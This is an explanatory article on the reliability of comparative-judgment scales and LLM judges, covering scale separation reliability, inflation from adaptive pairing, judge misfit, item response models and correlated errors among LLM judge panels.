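In comparative judgment, teachers see two pieces of work and choose the better one, usually without a marking scheme. Software then fits a Bradley–Terry scale to their choices. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes an early trial with 357 design portfolios from 17 schools in England and Wales. The 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons, which covered less than 6% of the possible pairs.

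The usual measure of reliability for such a scale is scale separation reliability (SSR):

SSR = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

The SSR estimates the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the pieces of work. In the portfolio trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 units and a typical standard error of 0.67, so the SSR was about 1 − (0.67/3)², or 0.95. According to the tutorial *Comparative Judgement for advancing research in applied linguistics*, an SSR of 0.70 typically takes 10 to 14 comparisons per item, 0.80 takes about 20, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37.

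Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, name split-halves reliability as the other widely used estimate. The analyst divides the judges into two groups, fits a scale to each group's choices and correlates the two scales. This takes more judgments but directly tests whether different judges would produce the same scores.

### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

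The portfolio trial paired work adaptively. After a few rounds, the software mostly matched portfolios with similar scores, because close comparisons are more informative. The information from a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one of the items wins. A pair at odds of 2 to 1 provides 89% as much information as an even pair, and a pair at 9 to 1 provides 36%.

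Adaptive pairing does produce this saving, but it can also make the SSR far too high. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that it can produce an SSR above 0.8 from random data.

As an extreme example, suppose that 100 essays are equally good and the judges flip coins. In the first round, 50 essays win and 50 lose. If the software then pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers, the first group's record against the second stays at 50 wins to 0, however long the judging continues, and the Bradley–Terry model will place the lucky essays far above the others. If the software instead paired essays at random for 19 more rounds, the two groups would meet about 480 more times, and the record would end near 290 to 240. Real adaptive systems let the groups mix more than in this example, so the effect is weaker, but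 they still collect too few comparisons between items far apart on the scale to correct early luck.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same inflation with real English essays. Adaptive judging gave an SSR of 0.97. The corresponding figure was 0.82 (0.84 in the final published version) when judges compared every possible pair in a subset of the essays, and 0.70 (finally 0.72) in a separate study without adaptive pairing. Yet the scores from the non-adaptive study correlated slightly better with an examiner's marks, so the higher SSR did not mean that adaptive judging measured the essays better.

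Kimbell reports a similar problem from the International Baccalaureate, where two teams of judges ranked the same essays. The SSR was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. The correlation should have been close to 0.95 if the SSR was right and both teams looked for the same qualities. The SSR may have been too high, but the teams may also have valued different qualities, which cannot be detected from one team's reliability statistics.

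The software's developers responded by keeping paired items at least 1.5 log-odds units apart and requiring at least 15 rounds before relying on the SSR. Bramley told Kimbell that this was sensible, but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worthwhile. At a gap of 1.5, the better item wins 82% of the time and a comparison provides 60% of the maximum information, so this spacing loses much of the efficiency that justified adaptive pairing.

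A better way to fit the scale might reduce the bias in its scores. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, simulated 100 items with 20 comparisons each and tested four penalties that keep scores from spreading too far. All four greatly reduced the bias with random pairing, but only one did so with adaptive pairing, where items met opponents with similar numbers of wins. The most common penalty depends on an item's share of wins and disappears when that share is half. Adaptive pairing pushes every item's share toward half, so this penalty has little effect. The penalty that worked adds a tiny fraction of a win and of a loss for each item against every other item, which in effect supplies some of the missing comparisons between distant items.

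### Leaderboards that favor close pairs

An AI leaderboard that samples close pairs more often faces the same risk in principle, but a large number of votes reduces it. Luck typically moves an essay's win rate by 11 percentage points over 20 comparisons against equal opponents, but moves a model's win rate by only 1.6 points over the 1,000 votes that Arena requires. Early luck therefore has little effect on an established model. It matters more during a new model's first few dozen votes, or in a small tournament where an LLM judge compares each model only with its neighbors.

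Arena's reweighting cannot supply results for pairs of models that were never compared. An evaluator can guard against this by reserving some comparisons for randomly chosen pairs and checking whether they give the same gaps between models' scores.

A high SSR for a whole pool would also be little evidence that the scale reliably separates the models that most readers want to compare. Suppose that every model's score has a standard error of 2.5 Elo points. If the scores of the whole pool have a standard deviation of 100 points, the SSR is above 0.999. Among ten leading models whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, it is 0.75, although the standard errors are the same.

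### Finding judges who do not fit

Comparative judgment software also calculates a misfit statistic for each judge, which Kimbell describes as a measure of how far the judge agrees with the group. The calculation starts with the win probability p that the fitted scale gives an item. If x is 1 when the judge chooses that item and 0 otherwise, the squared standardized surprise is

z² = (x − p)² / (p(1 − p))

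The squared standardized residual of a verdict is z² = (x − p)² / [p(1 − p)], where p is the modeled probability that an item wins and x is 1 if the judge chooses it and 0 otherwise. Choosing an item with a 10% chance of winning therefore gives a z² of 9. Outfit is the average z² over all of a judge's verdicts, and a few upsets between items far apart on the scale can dominate it. Infit divides the sum of (x − p)² by the sum of p(1 − p), so close contests count for more. Both should be near 1 if the judge's verdicts fit the model. Higher values suggest carelessness or unusual criteria, and values well below 1 mean that the verdicts are more predictable than the model implies.

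Adaptive pairing weakens this check because it favors closely matched items. When p is one half, z² is 1 whichever item the judge chooses, so even a judge who flips coins fits perfectly. That judge's outfit averages 1.25 on pairs at odds of 2 to 1, and 2.35 at the wider gap of 1.5 logits (odds of about 4.5 to 1), where a careless judge is much easier to notice.

Misfit measures how much a judge disagrees with the other judges, who may themselves be wrong. If nine judges prefer confident essays and the tenth checks the facts, the tenth will appear unreliable.

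Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, built a related statistic into the Bradley–Terry model for panels of LLM judges:

log-odds that judge k prefers i to j = (sᵢ − sⱼ) / σₖ

A judge with a large σₖ responds weakly or inconsistently to differences in quality, so its verdicts get less weight. The program estimates σₖ from the judges' preference probabilities without any human labels. Across eight small judges of news summaries, 1/σₖ correlated at 0.72 with agreement with human rankings and at 0.90 with freedom from circular triads, so it tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. The weighted panel's rankings correlated at 0.505 with human rankings, compared with 0.494 for an equally weighted panel and 0.504 for the best single judge. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the method will keep any consistent bias that most judges share.

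### Treating an LLM judge as an instrument

Other researchers test LLM judges in the way psychologists test a questionnaire. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, had seven judges rate texts and images under four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Each version plays the part of a question in a test, and the thing being rated plays the part of the respondent. In their graded response model, the probability of a score of at least k is

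P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − βₖ))

where θ is the quality of the text or image, βₖ is the threshold for score k, and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes quality under that version of the prompt.

Judges had to meet two requirements. The spread of quality within each score had to vary by less than 10% between versions of the prompt, and at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality had to reflect real differences rather than estimation error. No judge met both requirements on every criterion. GPT-4o came close on news summaries, where it met both for relevance, factual consistency and fluency but failed the first for coherence.

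All seven models were sensitive to the wording of the prompt when judging images, but their marginal reliability (the share of variance in the second requirement) was between 0.80 and 0.96. Their scores barely correlated with human ratings of the same images. The models therefore measured something quite precisely, but apparently not what the human raters were rating.

Zhu (2026) argues in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that a reliability below 0.7 need not mean the judge failed, because reliability also depends on how much the rated texts differ. All seven of Choi and colleagues' judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. If almost every reply was understandable, even a perfect judge would have had little variation to measure.

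Zhu demonstrates the problem using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge that checked short science answers against lists of ten facts. Zhu wrote the answers and so knew which facts each one contained. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a relative of coefficient alpha for yes-or-no items, which is high when answers that contain one listed fact tend to contain the others. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have had almost the same low KR-20, so the value should not be taken as the judge's reliability.

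In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed. A judge with 20% errors on a varied set of answers scored about the same (0.457) as a judge with 10% errors on a more uniform set (0.451). Two other borrowed statistics were low even for a judge that made no errors, and one of them, the dependability index, was between 0.54 and 0.68. Zhu recommends also calculating any such statistic on correct verdicts to show how much of its value comes from the test material.

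Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, asked whether people and LLMs find the same cases hard to judge. They used 1,600 news summaries that eight people had rated on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, and collected ratings from 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fitted the same kind of model to each group:

log-odds of score c + 1 rather than c = quality − rater's severity − severity of the criterion − threshold for that step

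A case's "residual hardness" is the average gap between its actual ratings and those the model predicts. The LLMs' and people's estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their residual hardness correlated at only 0.15. Factual consistency was harder for the LLMs, with 75% of cases above their median hardness compared with 51% for people. Coherence was harder for people, with 57% of cases above their median compared with 35% for the LLMs.

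An average over eight raters is noisy, which would weaken the correlation for hardness even if people and models found the same cases hard. But when Cong and colleagues compared only the three expert raters with the seven largest models, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09. A judge's good overall agreement with people is therefore a poor guide to which of its verdicts people should check.

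The LLM panel also had higher separation reliability than the human raters (0.95 compared with 0.86), partly because it had 17 raters instead of eight. An evaluator who considered only this statistic would choose the LLMs, even though their scores agreed only moderately with the human ones.

### Swapping the judge

The most direct test of reliability is to give the same comparisons to another judge. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges reassess 4,000 Arena battles among nine models, with the responses in both orders, and compared the results with the original human votes. They preregistered their hypotheses but dropped a sixth judge for logistical reasons after seeing some of the results.

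In the table, κ measures agreement with individual votes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column converts the rank correlations into the number of model pairs, out of 36, that the judge and human rankings put in the same order; random rankings would average 18.

| Judge | Same verdict in three runs | κ with human votes | Pairs in the human order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 0.30 | 34 |
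| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 0.27 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 0.20 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 0.22 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 81% | 0.05 | 21 |

Han and Kim predicted that rankings would stay similar across judges even if individual verdicts differed, with a median rank correlation (Kendall's τ) above 0.8. The median was 0.67, with a range of 0.17 to 0.89. GPT-6 Luna usually repeated its verdicts, but its ranking of the models matched the voters' only slightly better than chance. The two cheaper judges at the top agreed with voters more than the larger Claude models did. This shows that their preferences are closer to the voters' but does not show that they are more often right. With only nine models, the rankings alone cannot distinguish systematic disagreement from random error.

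Evaluators without human votes often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Human votes clearly favored one model in 23 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the voters' favorite in 22 of them and made the same mistake in the other, so checking one against the other did not reveal it. Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 pairs and agreed with the voters on seven. When Haiku and Luna reached the same clear verdict, they were right in seven of eight cases, but this left the other 15 pairs without a conclusion. Replication helped by filtering out a poor judge, but an evaluator without human votes would not know which judge was poor.

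### Why more verdicts can add little

Suppose that k judges assess the same item, that each verdict has error variance v, and that every two judges' errors have the correlation r. The variance of their average is

v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average of n independent verdicts has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent verdicts that the k verdicts are worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

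| Correlation between errors | 3 verdicts are worth | 9 verdicts are worth | 100 verdicts are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict in all three runs of every repeated battle, so the second and third runs did not change its results. Repeating a battle averages out noise in a less stable judge's verdict, but it does not remove any lasting preference.

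Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that had each been labeled by 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

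Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli counts any departure from the human majority as an error. But ambiguity cannot explain most of the correlation. Nine votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, and to 2.0 on pairwise preferences with definite correct answers. Asking the judges to reason before voting made their errors more alike.

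Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's worth to 1.9 votes. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped either. The best single judge did at least as well as the panel on most tasks, but an evaluator needs correct answers to identify it.

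In Han and Kim's study, three judges from different companies all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of battles, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. When a voter makes an odd choice, every sensible judge disagrees with it, so this figure exaggerates how much bias the judges share. Han and Kim also cite an Arena analysis in which voters agreed with a panel of twelve LLM judges only 60.6% of the time when the panel was unanimous.

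Collecting more prompts reduces sampling error but does not correct a judge whose preferences differ from the voters'. A hundred verdicts on a hundred prompts measure the judge's preference more precisely than a hundred verdicts on one prompt. If voters prefer model A in 52% of battles and the judge prefers it in 47%, more prompts will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Three of Han and Kim's judges failed to reproduce the voters' preference reliably on 6, 8 and 16 of 23 pairs, with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

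### When ordinary scores rank more reliably

An evaluator who has correct answers may not need pairwise comparisons. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) compares Bradley–Terry rankings with "global scores", which measure each model against reference answers, for example by accuracy. It concludes from two text classification tasks and one text generation task that global scores give more reliable overall rankings. Pairwise comparisons did worst when models were nearly identical or ties were common.

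Part of the pairwise method's trouble came from its rule for choosing winners. On a task about toxic comments, the model whose confidence was closer to the correct answer won, which rewarded models that always claimed complete certainty. The resulting ranking correlated at −0.23 with the ranking by accuracy. Rounding every model's confidence to yes or no raised the correlation to 0.93, even though it left 88% of comparisons tied. The task's "correct" answers were also the majority vote of the nine models under test, so its accuracy scores partly measured agreement with the other models.

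Pairwise rankings were less sensitive to rare but large errors than scores based on distance from a reference. When Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5% of a model's texts, its score on two such distance measures fell sharply, while its pairwise rank hardly changed. A model can lose at most one comparison per opponent on each ruined text, however bad the text is. This insensitivity is useful if the errors come from a fault in the test, but it would hide a model's occasional bad failures.

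### Consistent about the wrong feature

Repeat consistency, SSR and judge misfit all measure reliability. They can look good even when a scale isn't valid, that is, when it doesn't measure what the evaluator wants. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would repeat its verdicts exactly, its scale could have a high SSR, and a panel of such judges would show no misfit. Testing validity takes evidence from outside the verdicts.

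Researchers in education usually compare the scale with other marks for the same work. The applied linguistics tutorial reports one study in which the scale and the other marks correlated at about 0.90, and another in which 93.5% of judges' comments on essays concerned relevant features. In a third, inexperienced judges from a crowdsourcing site matched a group of linguists in both SSR and correlation with existing grades, though they needed 28 comparisons per essay instead of 24. Agreement with other marks is imperfect evidence, because two groups of teachers can both overrate long essays.

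An evaluator can test an LLM judge by constructing cases with known answers, as Zhu did. Claude Haiku 4.5 credited answers with 10.4% of the facts they were missing but rejected only 0.1% of the facts they contained, so it would pass answers too easily. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so those are the ones to rewrite first.
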